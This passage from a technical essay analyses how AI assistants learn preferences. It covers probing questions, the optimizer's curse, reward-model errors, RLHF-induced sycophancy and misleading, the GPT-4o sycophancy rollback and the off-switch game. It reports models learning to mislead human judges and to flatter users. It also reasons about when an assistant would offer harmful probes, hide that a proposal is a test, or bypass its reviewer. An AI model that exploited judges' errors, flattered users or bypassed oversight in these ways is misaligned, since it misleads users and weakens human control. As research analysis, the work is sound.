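Both terms are in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A choice between identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0. If half the possible people would certainly pick the first option and the other half the second, the choice scores 1 − 0 = 1. Both answers are equally hard for the assistant to predict, but only the second depends on what she wants.

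The error model supplies the term that the formula subtracts. Suppose she loses 1 unit of value for each metre per second by which the robot's speed differs from her ideal.

| Question | Information from a faultless judge | Information at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second? | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 2.5 or 7.5 metres per second? | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |

An assistant that assumes people answer without error has no reason to prefer the second question, although it would learn about 100 times as much from it.

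Leaving out the effort of checking causes a similar mistake. The large rewrite discussed earlier is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4 to the programmer, and the effort of checking it is 5 on the same scale. An assistant that ignores this effort expects 0.87 bits of information from her answer and so rates the rewrite as an excellent probe. The correct model gives 0.15 bits, because she would probably reject the rewrite whatever its value to her.

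### Easy questions in practice

Real people struggle with questions that a computer selects for being informative. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trained robots from human comparisons, sometimes by choosing the comparisons on which several reward models' predictions differed most. The two options often looked identical to people. The researchers let people skip difficult questions and mixed in more questions chosen at random.

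*DAPPER* (2025) measured how well people can tell similar options apart by giving them a target behaviour and asking which of two robot policies came closer to it. People judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but they could tell every pair apart once the difference passed 0.4 on the paper's scale. When they saw a difference, they were right more than 80% of the time even for the most similar pairs, so similarity led mostly to indecision rather than wrong answers.

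Bıyık and colleagues compared their information-based method with volume removal. They tested 15 people in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-based questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions. The samples were small, but this is better evidence than most in this field because real people judged the result by their own preferences.

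Letting a person say "about equal" also helps. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues use, someone who values two options equally gives this answer 46% of the time, and someone who prefers one by 3 units gives it 10% of the time. The answer therefore suggests that the gap is small, when a forced choice would have been random. Simulated people made fewer wrong choices when they had this option.

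In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea with a *distinguishability query*. The system shows a person two pairs of options. The person says which pair's options are easier to tell apart, then gives a preference for that pair only. This avoids the harder comparison, and the choice of pair suggests where the person's preference is stronger. In experiments on standard RLHF test problems, the method shows promise for learning from fewer answers, particularly in classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference matters most.

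However, ease of comparison can mislead an assistant just as acceptance rates can. If the programmer judges long rewrites much less precisely than short patches, she may find two patches easier to tell apart even though the choice between two rewrites matters more to her.

### The information frontier

The questions so far concern what the person wants. An assistant may also need to know how hard it is for her to check large changes, which is ρ in Zhu and colleagues' evaluability model. They use *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how strongly the probability of an answer depends on an unknown quantity, to ask which proposal reveals most about ρ.

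The calculation is short. If p is her chance of accepting, a small increase in ρ lowers p at the rate β g(d) p(1 − p). For a yes-or-no answer, Fisher information is the square of that rate divided by p(1 − p), which gives

information about ρ = β² g(d)² p(1 − p)

The factor g(d)² grows with distance, because the checking penalty hardly affects her response to a tiny change. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when she is equally likely to accept or reject, and shrinks towards zero as her answer becomes certain. Zhu and colleagues call the resulting pattern the *information frontier*.

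The table uses their earlier illustration again, with a gain of t at distance t, a penalty of t²/2 and β = 1. The last column shows roughly how many answers the assistant would need to estimate ρ with a standard error of 0.1. These counts rely on a large-sample approximation, so the smaller ones are only a guide.

| Distance | Chance she accepts | Information about ρ | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
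| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 425 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 | 25 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 | 22 |

The most informative proposal is close to distance 3, and she will probably refuse it. If ρ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, her chance of accepting would rise from 18% to 35% at distance 3, but only from 50% to 60% at distance 2 and from 62% to 65% at distance 1. Distance 2 is the best single offer. Proposing distance 3 instead lowers the expected gain by 0.45, so it is worthwhile only if the extra information adds at least that much to later gains.

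Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak always lies where she is more likely to reject than accept. The proof assumes that the penalty starts at zero, keeps rising with distance and grows without limit, and that the gain changes smoothly and becomes negligible compared with the penalty at large distances. The peak can't be at a distance where she accepts more than half the time, because the penalty eventually overtakes the gain, so at some greater distance she must accept exactly half the time. There p(1 − p) is at its maximum and g(d) is larger, so the information is greater. The peak can't be where she accepts exactly half the time either, because a slightly longer step barely changes p(1 − p) but still increases g(d).

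The result can fail if the gain grows with distance at least as fast as the penalty. If a change at distance t has a gain of t and a penalty of only t/2, she is more likely to accept than reject at every distance. Her answer is then most informative near distance 4.8, where she accepts 92% of the time.

The calculation also treats her values and sharpness as known, and learning everything at once is harder. A refusal rate of 82% at distance 3 is equally consistent with someone who gains 1 unit per step with ρ = 0.5 and someone who gains 0.4 units per step with ρ = 0.3. At distance 1, the first person accepts 62% of the time and the second 52%. An assistant therefore needs answers at several distances to distinguish dislike from difficulty, even if the calculation favors a single distance.

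### The probe-commit task

To test whether planning for information pays, Zhu and colleagues built a small task with two goals, each two steps from the start along its own branch, and a halfway point on each branch. The simulated user prefers one goal, and the assistant begins with even odds on which. It can make two proposals. The preferred goal is worth 5 to her and the other 4, while the halfway points are worth 1 on her branch and −3 on the wrong one. With ρ = 0.5, β = 1 and a squared distance, she accepts a first proposal with these probabilities:

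| First proposal | If on her branch | If on the wrong branch |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | 95% | 88% |
| A halfway point | 62% | 3% |

Either goal is a good offer, but the user's answer reveals almost nothing about which one she prefers. If she accepts the wrong goal, it is also too late to correct the mistake, because the right goal is then four steps away and a gain of 1 against a penalty of 8 gives it a 0.1% chance of acceptance. A halfway point is a poor offer, but her answer to it is good evidence of which goal she prefers.

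| Assistant | Reached her preferred goal | Average final value | Began with a halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 55.0% | 4.53 | Never |
| Two steps ahead, ignoring what the first answer would reveal | 55.5% | 4.54 | Never |
| Main two-step planner | 81.5% | 4.73 | Always |
| Two steps ahead, told everything about her | 99.5% | 4.98 | Never |

Looking two steps ahead made no difference unless the assistant also considered how the first answer would change its second proposal. The planner probed in every run when the wrong halfway point had a value of −2 or below, but it stopped probing when Zhu and colleagues raised the value from −3 to −1. At −1, the user would still have accepted the wrong point much less often than the right one (18% of the time against 62%), but the difference was too small to justify using a turn to probe.

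The gain in value is much less impressive than the gain in success. Probing raised the average final value by only about 0.2 units, because the wrong goal was worth nearly as much as the right one. The acceptance formula gives an expected advantage of just 0.04, so the simulated figure was probably somewhat high by chance. The simulation also subtracted nothing for a rejected proposal. Subtracting even 0.2 units for the attention she needed to read the probe would eliminate the benefit.

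Zhu and colleagues designed the task to make probing useful, and in their branching corridor the planner that ignored future answers did better. The task shows that a probe can help when ordinary proposals reveal little and mistakes are hard to undo. Both conditions might hold for a programmer choosing between two database systems, but usually not for one trying out small patches.

These results are compatible with the case for easy questions. By Bıyık and colleagues' measure, the halfway point yields 0.34 bits of information and a goal yields 0.01. A user on the wrong branch finds the halfway point easy to judge and almost always refuses it. A probe is informative when different people would answer it differently, even if the expected answer is "no".

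### When the best menu is also the best question

An assistant that can show several options together may be able to learn what a person wants without showing her a worse menu. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) compares two uses of a menu. The person can keep what she picks, or the assistant can treat her pick as an answer and then recommend something from all the available options. If she chooses without error, the best menu for the first use is also among the best for the second.

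In outline, the proof has two steps. First, the assistant can always recommend whichever option she picks, so a menu is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a final offer. Second, for any menu used as a question, the assistant's recommendations after each possible pick can form a new menu. A faultless judge will choose from that menu at least as well as the assistant would have chosen for her, so no question can be worth more than the best final offer.

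In the earlier example with options A, B and C, she is equally likely to value A at 3 and B at 0 or A at 0 and B at 3, and she values C at 2 in both cases. The table gives the average value she ends up with.

| Pair shown | Faultless, keeps her pick | Faultless, used as a question | β = 1, keeps her pick | β = 1, used as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| A and C | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.42 |

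The pair A and B is better for both purposes. Offering A and C also reveals a faultless judge's preference, since she picks C only if she would have wanted B, but if the interaction ends there, a judge who wanted B has to settle for C. At β = 0.2, the answer to either question is too unreliable to move the assistant from its safe recommendation of C, so neither question has any value.

The equivalence also suggests a way to search for questions when there are too many menus to check. Vendrov and colleagues describe a method in which the assistant starts with any menu, replaces each item with what it would recommend if the judge picked that item, and repeats until the menu stops changing. A replacement never makes the question worse if the judge is faultless, and can make it worse by only a limited amount if the judge makes Boltzmann errors.

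Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, use a slightly different rule for noisy judges. They choose the menu whose best option has the highest expected value, as if the judge would always find it, and allow for her errors only when they interpret her answer. Under the Boltzmann rule, they prove a limit on how much less it is worth to ask a noisy judge about this menu than to ask a faultless judge the best question. This limit is the most a judge can lose on average by picking badly from a menu, which is 0.28/β for two options. The limit is reassuring at β = 1, but at β = 0.2 it is 1.4, more than the whole value of asking in the example with A, B and C.

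In tests with two options per question and moderate noise, this rule beat the others on all but one problem, and progress was faster with four options than with two. One of the other rules did badly because it increasingly avoided showing the best option found so far. A comparison is only useful if the other option is a good reference point, though leaving out the best option would make sense if the system could measure each option's value directly. A programming assistant should likewise keep showing the programmer's favourite patch when it proposes new ones.

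Viappiani and Boutilier subtitled a later summary of their work "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" The probe-commit task seems to have such a tradeoff because the assistant can offer only one thing at a time, and an accepted proposal changes what she can easily check next. If the assistant could show both goals together, and her odds of choosing each over staying put were the same as before, she would pick her preferred goal 71% of the time and the other 26%, for an average value of 4.56 in a single turn. The probing plan needs two turns for an expected 4.55. With a menu, she has to look at two goals at once, but she might want either one.

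### What probing costs the person, and whether to tell her

Viappiani and Boutilier recommend asking few, well-chosen questions because answering takes time and mental effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for that effort from the information each question provides, and stop when no question's information exceeds its penalty. They prove that this stopping rule is optimal, because several questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. The proof doesn't extend to value, because two probes can be worthless separately but valuable together, as the earlier pair shows. The method also requires someone to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the user's time.

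A probe takes up the reviewer's attention, and she might also accept it. In the probe-commit task, a user shown the wrong halfway point accepts it 3% of the time and loses 3 units, at least until the next proposal. The danger is much greater with a reviewer who accepts what she can't check. Suppose her inclination to accept rises by half the square of the distance, and the assistant is trying to measure that inclination. A change at distance 3 that gains her 3 units reveals almost nothing, since she accepts it nearly every time. A change at the same distance that loses her 3 units provides about 270 times as much information, so an assistant that chose proposals only for their information would offer her the harmful change, which she accepts 82% of the time.

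Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the assistant should tell the person that a proposal is a probe. The argument against telling her is that it might change her answer. If she thinks nothing depends on her answer, she may read the proposal less carefully, and the assistant would then need a separate error model for announced probes.

The case for telling her is stronger. She normally has reason to treat a proposal as the assistant's honest suggestion, and she relies on that when deciding how closely to read it. If she discovers that some proposals were tests, she may become warier of all of them. A drop of 1 in her default log-odds would lower her chance of accepting the one-file reorganisation from 80% to 60%, and its expected gain from 4.00 to 2.98. The loss on that single later proposal is more than six times the 0.16 that the probe was worth.

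Openness also lets the assistant ask better questions. It could ask whether she wants only the bug fixed or the structure improved as well. If her reply is right 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.42, and answering takes her a few seconds. Vendrov and colleagues similarly suggest comparing partial descriptions of products with many attributes, each mentioning only a few of them. If her goals are too tacit for a plain question, the assistant can show her an example and say why it is asking, without applying the change even if she likes it. If the probe is a real proposal, the assistant should choose one that would leave her no worse off if she said yes.

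## Choosing proposals for approval selects the judge's errors

A programming assistant can write a hundred changes, predict how highly the programmer would rate each one, and propose the one with the highest predicted rating. Her rating of a change is its value to her plus her error in judging it, so a change can get the highest rating because it is good or because she overrates it. The expected-value rule for single proposals does not prevent the assistant from choosing an overrated change if it uses these ratings as its estimates of value.

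### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually too high. *Optimizer’s curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example of theirs in which three alternatives are all worth exactly 0. If the estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because errors then decide the winner less often. (Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this pattern held.)

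To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the candidates' values and the programmer's errors both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Her ratings are the sum of the two, so they have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 ratings is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of that rating, and the best-rated change is worth about 1.8.

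In general, if the values have variance σᵥ² and the errors have variance σₑ²,

expected value of a change rated r = r × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

Reducing a rating in this way is called *shrinkage*. When every rating has the same error variance, shrinkage doesn't change the order, so the top-rated change is still the best one to propose. The assistant needs the corrected figure when it compares the change with something outside the list. If adopting the change would take up a colleague's time worth 2.5 units, it would look worthwhile at its rating of 3.5 but not at its expected value of 1.8.

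An assistant that predicts her ratings from thousands of past verdicts has a different version of the problem, because of her errors, it learns mostly the ones she repeats. If she always overrates code with confident comments, the assistant will learn to predict those inflated ratings, and its search will favour confident comments as well as the qualities she really prefers.

### When some options are harder to judge

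The size of the judge's errors usually varies between candidates, which makes the selection effect much worse. Suppose 50 of the candidates are easy to check and 50 are hard, with the same spread of true values in each group.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of her error | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of her ratings | 1.12 | 3.16 |
| Average rating of the top-rated change | 2.5 | 7.1 |
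| Share of that rating due to value | 80% | 10% |
| Average value of the top-rated change | 2.0 | 0.7 |

An assistant that assumes equal errors for hard and easy changes will propose a hard change almost every time, even if it knows about the optimizer's curse, because shrinking every rating by the same proportion leaves the hard change rated highest. An assistant with the right error model shrinks the 7.1 to 0.7 and the 2.5 to 2.0, and proposes the easy change. Even if the first assistant searched a million hard changes, the top-rated one would be worth about 1.5, less than the top-rated of 50 easy ones.

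Her reluctance to accept large changes may not prevent this. If she marks down every hard change by 3 units for the effort of reading it, the best-rated one still averages 4.1. The difficulty of checking made the rewrite hard to get accepted when it was the only candidate, but across many candidates the same difficulty produces a wide range of errors, and the assistant can pick the change whose error raises its rating the most.

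With the right error model, the assistant should sometimes propose a hard change instead of a small one. If hard changes are worth 2 units more on average, the top-rated one has a rating of 9.1 and an expected value of 2.7. The assistant should then propose it, because shrinkage pulls each rating towards the average for that kind of change.

The estimate of her error doesn't have to be exact. In the original example, the assistant will usually prefer the easy change as long as it puts the standard deviation for hard changes above about 1.6, roughly half the true figure.

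### Rare but very large errors

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, then as the assistant searches more candidates, the top-rated one falls further short of its rating but also becomes more valuable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this gain in value can disappear if errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper examines how the average value of options rated above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If errors are light-tailed, like those of a bell curve, and independent of value, the average keeps rising, provided the possible values have no upper limit. If errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with values, the average eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random.

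To see why, suppose in a simplified example that the programmer judges 999 out of 1,000 changes perfectly but greatly overrates the other one. Suppose also that these rare errors vary so much in size that the largest one in the list determines which change is rated highest. The table compares the average value of the top-rated change in this case and in the earlier case of bell-curve errors.

| Candidates | Bell-curve errors on every change | Rare but huge errors |
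|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The second judge is much more accurate, and with 100 candidates the assistant does better by choosing for her approval. With 10,000 candidates, the list almost certainly contains a change she greatly overrates, and the assistant selects it.

In RLHF, the usual safeguard is a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, but Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make this penalty fail. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a reward above one million once in 10¹² tries. If training raises that to once in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 10 units, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. The other answers barely change, so the model is no more useful than before.

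Existing reward models may not be this fragile. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of them would score unusually highly. A language model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. However, they tested only two models, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of value, which they think is probably false in practice. For instance, when an answer's length is limited, adding persuasion may mean cutting useful content.

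### Models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model more convincing to people without making it more correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run tests.

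The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. For 250 questions per task, people then judged answers produced before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

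| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. For a fair comparison in the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The judges didn't put less effort into checking the trained models' answers. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

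After training, incorrect programs were also harder to check because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Reviewers couldn't easily follow the logic, so they relied on tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

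Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The program cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward models never saw the passages at all. In the setting with the general reward, they switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

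They didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut off, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

Their criticism is convincing for the question-answering task. A reward model without the passage can judge little except how persuasive an argument sounds, so most of the variation in its scores is error, as it is in the programmer's ratings of hard changes. The experiment is good evidence of what selection does under those conditions, but not of how often ordinary training creates them. The errors still carried over to the people, who did have the passage and were also more likely to approve the wrong answers that training had favoured.

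### Length, confidence and agreement

Judges also have predictable biases that a search can exploit. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. They also cite research by Singhal and others in which a model that learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, began to write longer, lower-quality answers.

More recent research has focused on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet people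 rated sycophantic responses 0.38 points higher for quality, trusted the AI more, and were more likely to say they would use it again, according to a regression in the paper's 2025 preprint. An assistant that chose responses by their ratings would therefore tend to choose ones that made its users less willing to repair conflicts.

The preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent in the data developers use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of Anthropic crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators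 in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. The datasets differed sharply in the cases that matter most, where the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the bias that an assistant learns to exploit depends partly on who the raters were and what the developers asked them to do.

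Even a weak preference can have a large effect under strong optimisation. Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake to an equally good answer that corrects it 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is about 0.36. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the original odds of endorsement by

exp(w × 0.36)

where w is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. If the original model endorses the mistake half the time, the trained model does so 59% of the time at w = 1, 86% at w = 5 and 97% at w = 10.

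Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(w × reward) than correcting answers. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can therefore make training increase agreement, even if correcting answers have the higher average reward.

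They then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward for about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy as the number of responses grew. It reduced sycophancy on the other questions, where corrections had the higher average reward, so an overall average could hide a serious problem in a minority of cases.

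Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because she may share the mistake in the prompt. They didn't test this, but it would apply to an assistant that learns from a single programmer, who both writes the prompts and judges the answers. If she thinks the bug is in the payment module but it is really in the date parser, she will probably underrate a patch to the parser.

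### How much of sycophancy comes from approval

Sycophancy in a finished model doesn't prove that training on approval caused it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had already reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy score after the previous stage, when they learned to imitate example answers.

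This is strong evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these three models. It is weaker evidence about human judges, because preference data doesn't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training process of one of the three, OLMo 3, using preference data generated by pairs of other AI models. The trained model's sycophancy closely followed the difference in sycophancy between the two models in the pair, even though no single example showed sycophantic agreement. Removing suspicious examples solved the problem only when it removed a large part of the data. Developers who inspect judgements one at a time could miss a bias like this.

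OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is a clearer case of selection by users' approval, which influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but positive results from trials with users persuaded the company to release it.

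An assistant can also become more agreeable after training simply because it knows more about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across the 14 models they tested. For a programming assistant that remembers the programmer's opinions, this effect may be a bigger problem than the weak preference for agreement in the training data.

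### Shrinking, searching less and settling

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian shrinkage, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It is the most direct remedy when errors differ between options, but the assistant has to know how large the errors are. The team can't tell from the ratings alone how much of their spread is error, and repeating the ratings reveals only the noise that varies from one rating to the next. The team could have an expert thoroughly check a random sample of changes and compare the results with the programmer's ratings. Adding a second reviewer takes less work. If his errors are independent of the programmer's, his rating of the top-rated hard change will average 0.7 instead of 7.1. If he shares her bias, he will overrate it too.

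Shrinkage also means giving up some excellent changes. The best of the 50 hard changes has a true value of about 2.2 on average, but an assistant with the right error model will almost never propose it, because it can't tell which change is best.

A known bias should instead be subtracted. This is simplest for length, which a program can measure exactly. For agreement, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with a reward gap of 0.36, the penalty is 0.36 for every answer that endorses a mistake. To apply it, developers need to detect agreement and know when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right. Under strong optimisation, the model may then learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment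 by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

Replacing the human judge with an automated one may just replace her biases with others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the instructions played those values down. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

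The assistant could also search less. In the example with rare but huge errors, it does much better with about 100 candidates than with 10,000. A KL penalty limits selection in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which a model's true performance declined once it had drifted too far from the original model. But searching less doesn't help with the mixture of easy and hard changes. With only one of each, the higher-rated change is worth 0.24 on average, compared with 0.7 with 50 of each.

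Satisficing is a less drastic limit, because the assistant can search any number of changes but settles for one that is good enough. Suppose it proposes a random change from those rated above 2. With rare but huge errors, only about 4% of these changes are overrated, so the proposal is worth about 2.3 on average, even with 10,000 candidates. If the threshold is 4, about 97% of the qualifying changes are overrated, and the average value falls to 0.1. Satisficing therefore works only if the threshold is modest. It also fails when some changes are harder to judge than others. With the 50 easy and 50 hard changes, about 88% of those rated above 2 are hard, and the proposal is worth only 0.6 on average.

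*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a version of satisficing to language models by maximising one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers harmless once their harmlessness score passed −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, so raising the score further would have had little benefit. In the main experiments, GPT-4's comparisons favoured the method over one that combined the scores. But because the method maximises the main score, it is still exposed to errors in that score, and an automated judge that shares those errors wouldn't reveal them.

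### Making proposals easier to check

The remaining approach is to reduce the errors. If the assistant has only the 50 hard changes to choose from, cutting the programmer's error from 3 to 0.5 raises the value of the top-rated change from 0.7 to 2.0. It would be worth giving up as much as 1.3 units of value to achieve this, for example by using a slower but plainer algorithm. If 50 easy changes are also available, making the hard ones equally easy to check raises the value only from 2.0 to 2.2.

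A developer could train for readability directly, but a judge can get that wrong too. Wen and colleagues measured readability by counting helper functions and calculating the complexity of the control flow. A model rewarded for those measurements could split its code into dozens of needless functions, just as a model rewarded for visible progress might fill the screen with reports. It would be better to reward the model when reviewers accept its good changes and reject its bad ones. That requires changes whose real quality the team already knows, and reviewers willing to spend time on some bad ones.

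## When the assistant should defer, act or withhold information

So far, the programmer's code has changed only when she accepted a proposal. Many assistants can also edit a file without asking, so they have to decide whether to propose a change or make it directly. Asking lets her stop a bad change, but she may also stop a good one.

### One proposal and a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest version of this decision. A robot is considering one action and doesn't know what that action is worth to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

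Suppose a change is worth 2 to the programmer with probability 0.8 and −2 otherwise. Making it without asking yields 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average. A programmer who judges faultlessly would allow the change only if it were good, so deferring to her yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless judge is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is, and that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

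A Boltzmann judge allows the good change with probability σ(2β) and the bad one with probability 1 − σ(2β), so deferring to her yields 2σ(2β) − 0.4. This exceeds 1.2 only if σ(2β) is above 0.8, which requires β above 0.69. (The same comparison, between her accuracy and the assistant's confidence, determined whether to offer her two options.)

| Sharpness (β) | Average result of deferring | Average result of acting |
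|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Faultless | 1.60 | 1.20 |

The more error the assistant attributes to her, the weaker its reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The assistant's own confidence also weakens its reason to defer. If it is 95% sure that the change is good, deferring is better than acting only when β is above 1.47, and at 99% only when β is above 2.30. An assistant that is certain has nothing to gain from asking anyone who might err.

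The size of the possible harm matters too. If the remaining 5% chance is of a loss of 10 instead of 2, the required β falls from 1.47 to about 0.52, because even a careless Boltzmann judge rarely allows a loss that large.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

advantage of deferring = variance × (average slope of her acceptance curve) − |mean| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

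The slope measures how strongly the human's verdict responds to value, so the first term is large when the robot is very uncertain about the value and she judges it well. The second term is what the robot would lose if her vetoes were unrelated to value. With a mean of 1 and β = 1, deferring is better than acting by about 0.2 units when the standard deviation is 2, but worse by about 0.1 when it is 1.

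A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their model is also limited because the human's verdict is the robot's only source of information about her values. If the robot could learn about them elsewhere, it might have reason to disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

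The reviewer's default response matters as much as her sharpness. Suppose a rewrite has an 80% chance of being worth 4 and a 20% chance of being worth −4, so acting without asking yields 2.4. At β = 1, deferring yields 3.13 if she can check the rewrite easily. If she can't, deferring yields 2.61 when she accepts by default (5 in the log-odds, as before) and 0.86 when she rejects by default (−5). The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass her only if she rejects what she can't check.

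### When the estimate of her errors is wrong

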